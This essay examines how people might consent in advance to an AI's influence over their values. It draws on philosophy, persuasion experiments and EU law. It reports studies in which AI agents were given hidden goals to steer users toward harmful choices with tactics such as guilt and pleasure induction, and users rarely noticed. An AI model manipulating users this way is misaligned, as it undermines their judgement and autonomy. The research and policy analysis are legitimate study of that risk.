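# Prior consent and user-set boundaries on AI influence over personal values

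## What it means to permit an AI's influence in advance

Prior consent to AI influence means that a person decides, before an AI system tries to change her mind, how it may do so. For example, a woman who lives alone and talks to an AI assistant most evenings might tell it that it may argue with her about politics as hard as it likes, but may not use her loneliness to persuade her. If she later drops her opposition to a housing scheme because the assistant showed her figures on local rents, it has kept to her terms. It would have broken them if she had changed her mind because it was curt whenever she disagreed and affectionate when she came round, even if she had reached the same opinion and that opinion was right.

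An AI assistant can change what a person cares about as well as what she believes. If she comes to hold a false belief about rents, for example, she can check it against rent figures. A change in what she cares about is harder to catch, because afterwards she judges it by the standards it left her with. Asking her permission beforehand at least lets her decide by the standards she had before the change.

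### Preferences about how preferences change

A value is something a person cares about lastingly and uses to judge her particular wants and choices. She might, for example, value treating tenants fairly. Preferences are more varied and often more fleeting. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something, so habits and emotional reactions count as well as considered judgements. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys gambling and wishes he did not has a meta-preference that conflicts with his first-order preference. Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

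The idea behind consent to influence comes from the same article, which set out preference-change preferences, or preferences about the process by which one's preferences may change. The woman might wish she cared more about local politics. That is a meta-preference, and an assistant could satisfy it by being good company only on evenings when she talked about the council. She would then have the preference she wanted, but she could still object to how she acquired it. Franklin and colleagues take their reason for respecting that objection from the philosopher Ben Colburn. When a process changes people's preferences without their awareness, they cannot correctly understand where those preferences came from, and this interferes with their autonomy. This account rules out subliminal techniques and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

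The article is vaguer about whose preferences these are. It draws them mainly from scholars' guidance for people who design choices, such as Cass Sunstein's "right not to be manipulated" and Richard Thaler's advice to make good choices easy and remove friction that serves only the designer. It concludes that there is strong reason to want influence that avoids manipulation, has the person's interests in mind and helps her towards her own goals. That standard applies to everybody, while the woman's instruction is more personal. She allows harsher argument than many people would want and forbids a kind of warmth that others might welcome. Schemes of prior consent let each person decide for herself what influence she prefers. They also go a step further than the article by having her give permission based on that preference (preference-change consent).

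### Persuasion and manipulation

Her instruction also assumes that the assistant can tell arguing from exploiting. She uses "persuasion" narrowly, to mean influence through reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) uses a stricter definition by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One party rationally persuades another if he gets her to adopt an attitude only by giving her reasons, she adopts it because she recognises those reasons, and he intends all of this. The rent figures fit this definition well enough if we set aside the question of whether software can intend anything.

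Two of McKenna's examples show how hard it can be to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. A film of a factory farm with almost no narration states no argument, yet it gives viewers moral reasons, and those who change their minds because of it may be responding rationally. An appeal that stirs emotion is therefore not automatically unacceptable. In the other example, a philosopher plainly manipulates his audience even though he gives them only reasons, because he heavily slants his summary of the arguments for and against his favourite view. This case is more awkward for an assistant, which could manipulate a user by selecting what to include, even if every sentence it produced were true and relevant. A user who tells an assistant "You may argue with me" has not said whether it may argue only one side.

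Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and philosophers dispute whether it must also be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that online manipulation uses information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting weak points in how she decides. This view has some merit, since a person who notices the influence can allow for it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation is careless influence, which may or may not be hidden.

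Suppose the assistant tells the woman outright that it enjoys their evenings less when she defends the other party. It has concealed nothing, so this isn't manipulation under the covert definition, though Klenk's account leaves room to count it. The choice of definition matters in practice because disclosure solves the problem only when the problem is concealment. A consent scheme built on the covert definition could let the assistant use her loneliness to influence her as long as it told her so. She forbade any use of her loneliness, hidden or not, so a scheme meant to honour instructions like hers probably needs the broader definition.

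### What a scheme has to settle

A user can consent to an AI's influence in one sentence typed into a chat window, but that leaves much unspecified. A fuller scheme requires answers to six questions, and most of the difficulties with prior consent arise from one of them.

- Who chooses? In the example the user does, though the company behind the assistant has already chosen the defaults. A tempting shortcut is to let the system infer her wishes from her conduct. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that tells against this: without some prior assumption about what is normal or good, nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational she is from watching what she does. If she keeps returning to the assistant on bad evenings, her behaviour alone will not show whether she wants that or regrets it.

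- Which influences does the choice cover? She named a subject (politics) and a method (her loneliness). Much influence involves no argument at all. In the causal model that Franklin and colleagues propose, preferences respond to a person's surroundings, to her skills and to her own past behaviour, since people often come to like what they already do. An assistant that merely arranged her evenings could change what she cares about without mentioning politics.

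- When does she make it? The permission has to precede the influence, but a user who writes her rules after a year of nightly conversation has already undergone a good deal of it. Her consent may then result from earlier influence that needed consent of its own, which is the regress of consent.

- How can she change it? If she can lift the ban in a moment, the assistant has only to bring her to that moment. If she cannot lift it at all, it binds her even after she has thought again for good reasons.

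- Who enforces it? In the simplest version the assistant does everything: the same model reads the rule, decides whether a given remark exploits loneliness, and holds itself back. An outside monitor would be more independent, but somebody or something would then have to read her conversations.

- How does anyone check the results? She could report on her own experience, or compare her views before and after, or say whether she approves of the change once she knows how it came about.

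### Evidence that the influence is real

This matters in practice because AI systems can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary members of the public. Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their attitude to it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. They did not know whether their partner was human.

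In the first two studies, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points relative to a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. This was about 6 points more than the elite debaters moved them. After coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by about 4 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

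The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The researchers favour quantity of information as the explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12. Across all human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. So the woman in the example permitted the method that worked best, and her ban on exploiting loneliness would not restrict it.

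People mostly could not tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that her partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. This kind of influence looks like persuasion from the outside, but persuasion requires that the person can inspect the reasons and reject them, which is hard to do with 37 claims in fifteen minutes. Permission to argue may not protect people much unless it includes terms about accuracy and pace.

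Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, looked at the other half of her instruction. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral agent had instructions to serve the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal that earned it 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third agent had the same goal plus a catalogue of psychological tactics. All three received the participant's personality scores. Participants read invented scenarios, some about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug, an online clothes shop) and some about emotional trouble (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend, criticism at work). They rated four options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten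 turns.

| Share of cases that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional trouble | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden goal in the purchase scenarios. The gap is large in both sets of figures. The agent with a hidden goal caused harmful shifts almost as often without the catalogue of tactics as with it, which suggests that a list of forbidden techniques would, on its own, miss much of the danger. More than a quarter of purchase decisions also got worse after people talked to the neutral agent, and Sabour and colleagues suspect that biases in the underlying model are the cause.

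Participants' impressions of the agents count against any scheme that depends on users noticing a breach. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% of people found the agent with the hidden goal helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. Fewer than one in ten of those who talked to either manipulative agent about emotional trouble mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers did not ask directly. In these scenarios, the agent with the catalogue used what the researchers call pleasure induction most often, in 45.8% of its responses compared with 5.1% for guilt trips, so a lonely user might well describe the conversation as pleasant.

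Some experiments find only small effects. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people consider a controversial topic. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot set to oppose them, and others only read an opposing statement. Participants' opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's stance moved much more, towards the participant's. This may partly explain the small effect, since an opponent that concedes points is less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, had prompted their models with the strategy that earlier work had found most effective. When the chatbot had personal information about the participant, both sides shifted further, and participants were poor judges of how far it had influenced them. Jiang and colleagues also warn that chatbots that adapt too readily may reinforce the views people already hold. A user who sets boundaries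 with only opposing arguments in mind would not think to mention this kind of influence.

These three experiments measured attitudes to policies, small donations, ratings of hypothetical options and opinions on set topics, but not values. A person's attitude to a housing policy can change a lot while the concern for tenants behind it stays the same. Only Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, re-surveying 2,782 people from the policy experiments five to ten months after their conversations. Previous follow-ups had waited only one or two months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the donors were offered another £1. This evidence suggests that a single conversation has only a small lasting effect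 on a person's opinions, and it is too weak to show a change in what she cares about.

Prolonged use of an AI may be more worrying than any single conversation. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, argues that brief contact with an untrusted source should not sway people much, but that friends and partners probably sway them a good deal, and that an AI companion might become as influential as a charismatic and opinionated spouse. Its estimates are guesses, and it concedes that lasting changes in conviction are much harder to measure than what someone says straight after a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they found. Testing that for values would mean recording what people care about before months of ordinary use, and comparing them with similar people who used a different assistant or none.

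## Choosing which kinds of influence to allow

The most direct way to get someone's permission for an influence is to describe it and ask. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, proposed this for recommender systems, the software that picks what a video site or news app shows next. In their method, called preference-change consent, the system predicts how an item would change the user's preferences, tells her the prediction, and asks whether she is comfortable with the change before showing her the item.

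Suppose a video site predicts that a series about marathon runners would make the woman from the earlier example keener on exercise, but also less satisfied with the short walks she takes now. She might want only one of these changes. Under the scheme, she would hear about both before the first episode.

Ashton and Franklin were responding to a known problem. A recommender does better at predicting its users if it makes them more predictable, so training it to maximise engagement gives it an incentive to change what they like. Other researchers had tried to remove that incentive, or to penalise any shift that a user would not have undergone on a random selection of items. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome the shift. Studying what caused a change cannot reveal whether the person wanted it, so the system has to learn her meta-preferences as well. They set out the possible combinations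 in a small table:

| | She likes something | She dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| She likes having that preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She dislikes having that preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film and wishes he didn't has a guilty pleasure. The woman who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself has a guilty hatred. This table alone can't determine which influences a person would permit, because someone can have a guilty pleasure and be content to keep it. Ashton and Franklin therefore also consider what people want their future preferences to be. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, since he feels he is missing out on good cooking. A recommender would wrong him if it changed him against his wishes, but avoiding all influence can also fail users, as it would if the recommender kept his tastes as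 they are by never showing him a mushroom recipe.

Ashton and Franklin's real-world precedent is film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The certificate doesn't predict how the film will affect anyone, but a viewer who knows how she reacts to violence can work that out herself. This is less than they ask of a recommender, but it is far easier to do. The precedent applies only partly to AI assistants, because a film is finished before anybody rates it, whereas an assistant composes each reply in response to what the user has just said. Since the conversation can't be classified in advance, the user can only specify beforehand which kinds of influence it may contain.

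### By technique, by subject or by direction

One option is to let users choose from a list of persuasion techniques. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) grouped the ways a chatbot can persuade into six mechanisms and ranked them by how likely each is to damage people's ability to make their own decisions. They chose the six from a literature review and workshops, and say the list is incomplete and the ranking inexact.

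| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, threats, pressure to conform, gaslighting | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated emotion, talk of "I" and "me" | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
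| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, framing, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to the user's views or personality | Lower |

The woman's ban on exploiting her loneliness spans several rows. An assistant would probably exploit it by simulating affection and hinting at a relationship, which fall under anthropomorphism and rapport. It would know she was lonely through personalisation, the lowest-ranked mechanism. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that personalisation can make the worse mechanisms more effective, and they cite evidence that human-like appeals work especially well on people looking for company. A user who allowed everything marked "lower" and forbade everything marked "higher" could still leave herself open to this kind of exploitation.

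A user could instead sort influence by subject, and open some topics to persuasion while closing others, such as religion or relationships. Or she could name a direction of change, as the mushroom-hater might. To see how these differ, suppose the woman decides she would like to exercise more and writes her permission in each form:

- By technique: "You may give me facts and reasons that suit my situation, but no flattery, guilt or social pressure."
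- By subject: "You may influence me on health and politics, but not on religion or relationships."
- By direction: "Help me care more about exercise."

The table shows which of these rules would let the assistant make five different attempts to influence her.

| What the assistant does | Technique rule | Subject rule | Direction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate figures on walking and heart disease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
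| Tells her that her neighbours will think less of her if she gives up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives sound reasons why she should exercise less | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives sound reasons to drop a friend who keeps her from the gym | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives sound reasons to leave her church | Yes | No | No |

A rule that limits only the assistant's techniques doesn't limit what the user ends up believing, so the assistant could argue her out of her religion as long as it argued fairly. A rule that limits only the subjects on which it may influence her would still let it shame her about the permitted ones. Most people would probably think first of a rule about the direction in which her values may change, but that rule could make the assistant resist a change she wants.

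If she insisted that an influence pass all three, only the figures on heart disease would be allowed. That is safer, but it would stop the assistant from telling her to rest when she has hurt her knee. A rule about direction should probably restrict what the assistant campaigns for and leave it free to give warnings and answer questions. She would set separately how hard it may press when she disagrees, and some influences may have to stay off limits whatever she writes.

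### How well each rule would hold

Rules about technique have the most evidence behind them, but that evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read cards slanted towards one option, while others chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues from a list of eight drawn from El-Sayed and colleagues' work, including guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. In the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or make up information.

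The researchers used another language model to count the cues in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views on policy, although both did better than the cards. The extra cues did seem to help on some measures in the other subjects, strengthening more people's existing leanings on investments and leading more people to switch sides on supplements.

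So a ban on these eight techniques would often have changed what people heard but not the outcome. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that a catalogue of psychological tactics made an agent with a hidden goal hardly more effective. Some of the cues may backfire. In the conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

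There is still a good reason to let users ban techniques. El-Sayed and colleagues separate the harm of an outcome from the harm of the process, and they hold that manipulation wrongs a person by undermining her judgement, even if it doesn't change what she thinks or does. The woman objects to an assistant that exploits her loneliness, whether or not it succeeds. Banning the technique can meet that objection, but it can't do much to prevent her opinions from changing. A user who wants that needs to restrict the assistant's goals as well.

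The same studies give some support to setting rules by subject. The model was most effective on investments, less so on policy and least effective on supplements, and results in one area did not reliably predict results in another. On supplements, the version without the list of cues strengthened people's existing leanings less than the cards did. This may be partly an artefact, because the supplement cards were presented as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive. Still, a user who has found an assistant easy to resist on diet shouldn't assume she could resist it on her savings. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or romance, where a user like this woman might most want a boundary.

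Subjects also overlap. Advice about the gym is also advice about how she spends her evenings, and therefore about whom she sees. A program that sorted conversations by topic might classify the remark about her friend as health and allow it.

Rules about direction are the least precise. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve some further end, identity, and abstract values. A user's request to "help me care more about exercise" could refer to any of them. The assistant might help her enjoy walking, convince her that exercise would improve her sleep, encourage her to think of herself as an athlete, or lead her to value self-discipline above comfort. She may have had only the first in mind, and the later ones would probably change much more of her life.

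The instruction has no stopping point either. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone whom an AI persuades, by rational means, to eat more healthily, and who then develops an eating disorder. They also point out that counting calories can help one person reach a healthy weight but harm someone who is already underweight. "Help me enjoy walking enough to go three times a week, then leave it alone" would be a much better permission, because it specifies which preference may change and when the influence should end.

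### What an informed choice would require

In medicine, consent normally counts only if the patient understands what she is agreeing to. Consent to preference change requires the same understanding, so the system has to predict its own effect on a particular person. Kanwal and Tran list models that can make such predictions among the things researchers still need to develop. The task is difficult partly because nobody can observe preferences directly, so a system has to infer them from what a person says and does. Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues measure how far the average participant moved, which is of little help in predicting how one conversation will affect a particular person, and even less in predicting how it will affect her values.

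Good forecasts would also create a problem, because a system that could tell a user exactly how each reply would change her could also pick the reply that would change her most.

Ashton and Franklin have a more modest suggestion that requires no forecast. The recommender could show the user its current estimate of her tastes and the past choices behind it. If it has wrongly inferred that she loves musicals from the 1970s, she can correct it, and it can then treat those choices as an anomaly. She is in a much better position to check a claim about her present tastes than one about what she'll care about next year.

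The phrasing of a question can also sway the preferences people state, as Franklin and colleagues note. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for their preferences even helps to form them. They cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, though the odds are identical. An assistant could describe the same month of conversations by asking "Would you like to become more open to other views?" or "May I try to weaken your convictions?", and the two questions would surely get different answers. This is a reason for somebody other than the assistant to write the consent question. Even then, as Ashton and Franklin concede, a system might first change the user's meta-preferences and then ask for permission.

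Asking about one item at a time also misses slow change. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long-running conversations can persuade people in increments too small to notice. The woman might accept a hundred tiny shifts, each accurately described, and be dismayed by the total. An honest request would therefore have to describe where the influence is likely to lead, which is harder to predict than the effect of any single step.

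### Changes that nobody can picture beforehand

Even with a perfect forecast, a person might not know enough to choose. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning they teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and change what she cares about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. A woman without children can read many accounts of parenthood, but on Paul's view she still can't know what it will be like for her, and she may later judge the choice by values she does not yet have.

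Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, applies this to therapy that uses psychedelic drugs. Patients often report "mystical" experiences, and their outlook, values and priorities can shift for a long time afterwards. Jacobs argues that a patient cannot grasp these effects when she decides whether to take the drug. More information would not obviously help, because even if a doctor told her she had an even chance of becoming more spiritual, she would still not know what being more spiritual would mean to her.

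Most of what a recommender does is much less dramatic than this. Ashton and Franklin contrast a fast-food restaurant, which can change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, with a chronic illness, which can change that wish. A suggested video usually has the first kind of effect, but an AI companion that someone confides in every night for years might have the second, though this is a guess.

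The best reply to Jacobs is that people already agree to be changed without knowing exactly how. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, argues that patients often know enough to consent to psychedelic therapy. They know they want to get out of a bad state and that the treatment offers an effective way to do so. They don't need to picture who they will be afterwards. The same seems true outside medicine. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people willingly submit to persuasion in educational coaching, weight management and skills training. A student who enrols on a philosophy course cannot know which of her convictions will survive it, but hardly anyone thinks this makes her consent invalid.

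This reply seems right, but it covers some permissions better than others. The woman's request about exercise fits it fairly well, since she is unhappy with how she is now and knows roughly what would count as an improvement. An open invitation to change her politics fits it badly, because she isn't trying to escape her political opinions and there is no agreed test of whether new ones would be better. Villiger's argument also relies on the treatment being effective, and an assistant that offers to change what someone cares about would need comparable evidence that its methods work. Therapy also usually has an end date and a therapist who is accountable for it.

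The timing of a request for consent also matters. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, a literature review, found that unpredictable long-term changes in patients and their beliefs make it harder to tell them what to expect. It also found that judging whether a patient is able to consent is especially difficult while the drug is acting on her. An emotional conversation may pose a similar but milder problem, so an assistant seeking permission to discuss a user's marriage should ask when she is calm, not when she is in tears.

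### What people say they want

There is little direct evidence on which influences people would permit. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the values mentioned in answers to PRISM, an existing survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Respondents had imagined instructing an AI and had written two to five sentences on how it should and should not behave.

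In the study, 18% of people opposed an AI that tries to influence its users, making this the most widely rejected trait. Nobody asked respondents about influence, and about four in five did not mention it, so the result does not show that the other 82% had no objection. Among the 282 who did mention it, 265 were against it, 12 were in favour and 5 were mixed or unclear. The category also included complaints about bias, so some of the 265 may have wanted neutral answers but had no view on persuasion. Coding such answers takes a good deal of judgement, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

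People gave two main reasons for their opposition. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others distrusted whoever might be behind the influence, whether designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. A permission scheme directly addresses the first group's concern but does less for the second group, who would have to trust the same company to honour the permission.

Many respondents also asked for behaviours on El-Sayed and colleagues' list of persuasive mechanisms. About 22% wanted politeness and 23% wanted some form of warmth or helpfulness. They were split on whether an AI should behave like a human, which 131 people asked for and 76 rejected. A default that switched off every mechanism on the list would therefore remove much of what people like about these systems, and no single setting for human-like behaviour would suit everyone.

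Respondents often wrote conditional instructions, which is perhaps the most useful finding for designing such schemes. One said that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". This is a simple form of prior consent, with a default that the user can lift. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that companies usually learn what people want by having them choose between two answers, and such a choice can't express a condition.

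The responses users pick can also misrepresent what they want. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. But when the researchers checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with AI models, they found two in which the user had picked the response with the most errors. A system that learned only from those picks would have been wrong about what these users wanted, which is a reason to ask them.

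### Consent fatigue

The more often a service asks for permission, the less each answer means, a problem known as consent fatigue. Online privacy notices are a familiar example. They are long and appear when people are trying to do something else, so many people click "accept" to dismiss them. Most of these clicks are poor evidence of an informed decision.

Preference-change consent in its original form would be an extreme case, since a person who scrolls past a hundred items in an evening would face a hundred questions, each about a small and uncertain change in herself. A menu of techniques has the opposite problem, because users would face every choice at once. El-Sayed and colleagues divide their six mechanisms into 37 features, from mimicry to the decoy effect, in which a third option makes one of the other two look better. Without the five that matter only for systems with a body or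 an avatar, the menu would still have 32 switches, and most users would need several of them explained. Even the PRISM respondents, who had signed up to take a survey, wrote only 40 words on average when asked to set out principles for an AI.

Rules by subject are probably the easiest for people to use, because people already know what religion and politics are. A workable scheme might start with a few subjects and a short list of forbidden methods. The assistant would ask about direction only when the user says she wants to change, and would interrupt her again only before attempting something her answers did not cover.

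Most people would still leave most settings alone, so the company's defaults would decide what influence they received. El-Sayed and colleagues' list includes defaults as a way to steer people without removing any of their options. A company that preset "may influence me on any subject" would therefore be using one of the techniques the menu is meant to control. The conditional answers in PRISM suggest a better default, in which the assistant does not try to change what a user cares about until she asks it to.

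## Limits that users cannot waive

Users can choose what influence to allow only within limits set by legislators and AI companies. Suppose the woman in the example drops her rule and tells the assistant to use whatever works on her, including guilt and her loneliness. In the European Union, the company behind the assistant could still be breaking the law if the assistant did this. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules that restrict their models even when a user asks for something else. These limits also protect people who never open the settings.

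### The ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright. Harmful manipulation is one of them, under Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide this ban into four conditions. A practice is illegal under the article only if it meets all of them:

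1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

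The duty falls mainly on companies that build AI systems or offer them to customers, and it covers general-purpose chatbots. Someone who uses an assistant for purely personal purposes does not have the duties of a business that deploys one. The woman could therefore ask for guilt trips without breaking any rule, but the company would still have to take reasonable precautions against harmful ones.

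The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation. Using someone's loneliness against her fits this description. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a model can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data or from being trained to produce answers that raters like. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. Disclosing a technique does not by itself exempt it, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. On this point the law is closer to Klenk's broad account of manipulation than to the view that manipulation must be hidden.

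"Subliminal" has a broader meaning here than in psychology. An early draft of the article banned only subliminal techniques. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that in the usual scientific sense these are stimuli too faint to notice, whose effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, so the ban would miss targeted advertising, slanted search results and most other influence that worries people. The paper proposed including any technique likely to leave a person unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effect on her decisions, values or beliefs. The Commission's guidelines now use almost the same test, and the final law added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban.

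To judge whether a technique distorts behaviour, regulators normally ask how it would affect an average member of the group it targets. This would be a poor test for an assistant that has learned one user's weak points over a year of conversation. The guidelines therefore allow regulators to consider the effect on the particular person when the manipulation is personalised. Under the guidelines, making an informed decision also includes knowing how the AI might affect one's behaviour.

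The requirement of significant harm excludes more cases than any other. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it builds up over time, and how vulnerable the person is. In the Commission's examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide could meet this standard, but one that simulates emotion to keep people engaged, without being likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, would not. Even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. The Commission doesn't say in this example whether the smokers agreed to the method.

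If the assistant used the woman's loneliness to win her over to the housing scheme, the technique would probably count as manipulative, but a changed opinion about housing is not a significant harm. This article therefore allows it, and she would still need her own rule to forbid it. If the assistant used her loneliness to talk her into a ruinous investment, the article would probably apply even if she had given permission.

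Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not list loneliness, but the Commission accepts that exploiting other weaknesses can fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply these conditions.

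### Where consent comes in

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act makes no exception for users who agree to manipulation. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an exception for subliminal techniques in approved therapy if patients gave specific informed consent. The final law instead addresses medicine in a recital. Recitals explain the reasons for a law and are not binding, but judges use them to interpret unclear provisions.

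Recital 29 of the EU AI Act exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, from the Act's prohibitions on manipulative and exploitative practices when practitioners follow the applicable law and medical standards. It gives patients' "explicit consent" as an example of such a standard. Consent is therefore one safeguard among several in a setting that already has professional rules, and a user's consent alone does not make a companion app a medical treatment.

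Outside medicine, the European Commission treats consent as one sign that an influence is lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but the system should be open about its aims, give accurate and relevant information, and help people weigh it for themselves. The EU's highest court has held in consumer cases that even true information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, so accuracy alone is not enough. This offers some protection against the one-sided summary in McKenna's example of the manipulative philosopher.

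The Commission also describes an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language faster. It does not consider this manipulative if the app operates openly and learners freely choose to use it. Learners would not notice each stimulus, but they would know the method and the purpose, and the purpose would be their own. A prior consent scheme asks users to approve something similar. The example suggests that a user's permission could help make a technique lawful when she understands it and it serves her aims. Her permission would probably carry little weight if she could not resist the technique and was likely to suffer significant harm. This is only an interpretation of non-binding guidelines, and courts could disagree.

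### Changes in preference that the ban may miss

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that a ban focused on behaviour may overlook changes in what people prefer. An AI could distort a person's preferences with no visible result at first, and the harmful behaviour might follow much later. They propose an express ban on systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. They were commenting on the Parliament's 2023 text, but the final article still refers only to behaviour.

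The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap. They cover serious interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, allow for psychological harm that builds up over time, and do not require the harm to have happened yet. But a regulator must still find a plausible link from the technique to a distorted decision, and from that decision to significant harm. If a year of conversations leaves the woman caring less about tenants, there may be no single decision to identify, and the people harmed most may be tenants she has never met.

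A wider ban would be hard to apply, because almost every recommender changes its users' preferences to some degree. The words "purposefully and materially" would exclude most ordinary changes, but a regulator would still have to establish what a person's preferences were before using the system and what they would have become without it. The Commission also holds that bans carrying such large fines should be interpreted narrowly. The gap described in the objection is real, but a law against distorting preferences would need better ways to measure them.

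### Rules for platforms, shops and companions

The EU's Digital Services Act sets further limits for online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. The ban applies even if the design causes no significant harm. Article 27 makes platforms explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data to predict what somebody is like or will do. They must keep this version available even to users who choose a personalised feed.

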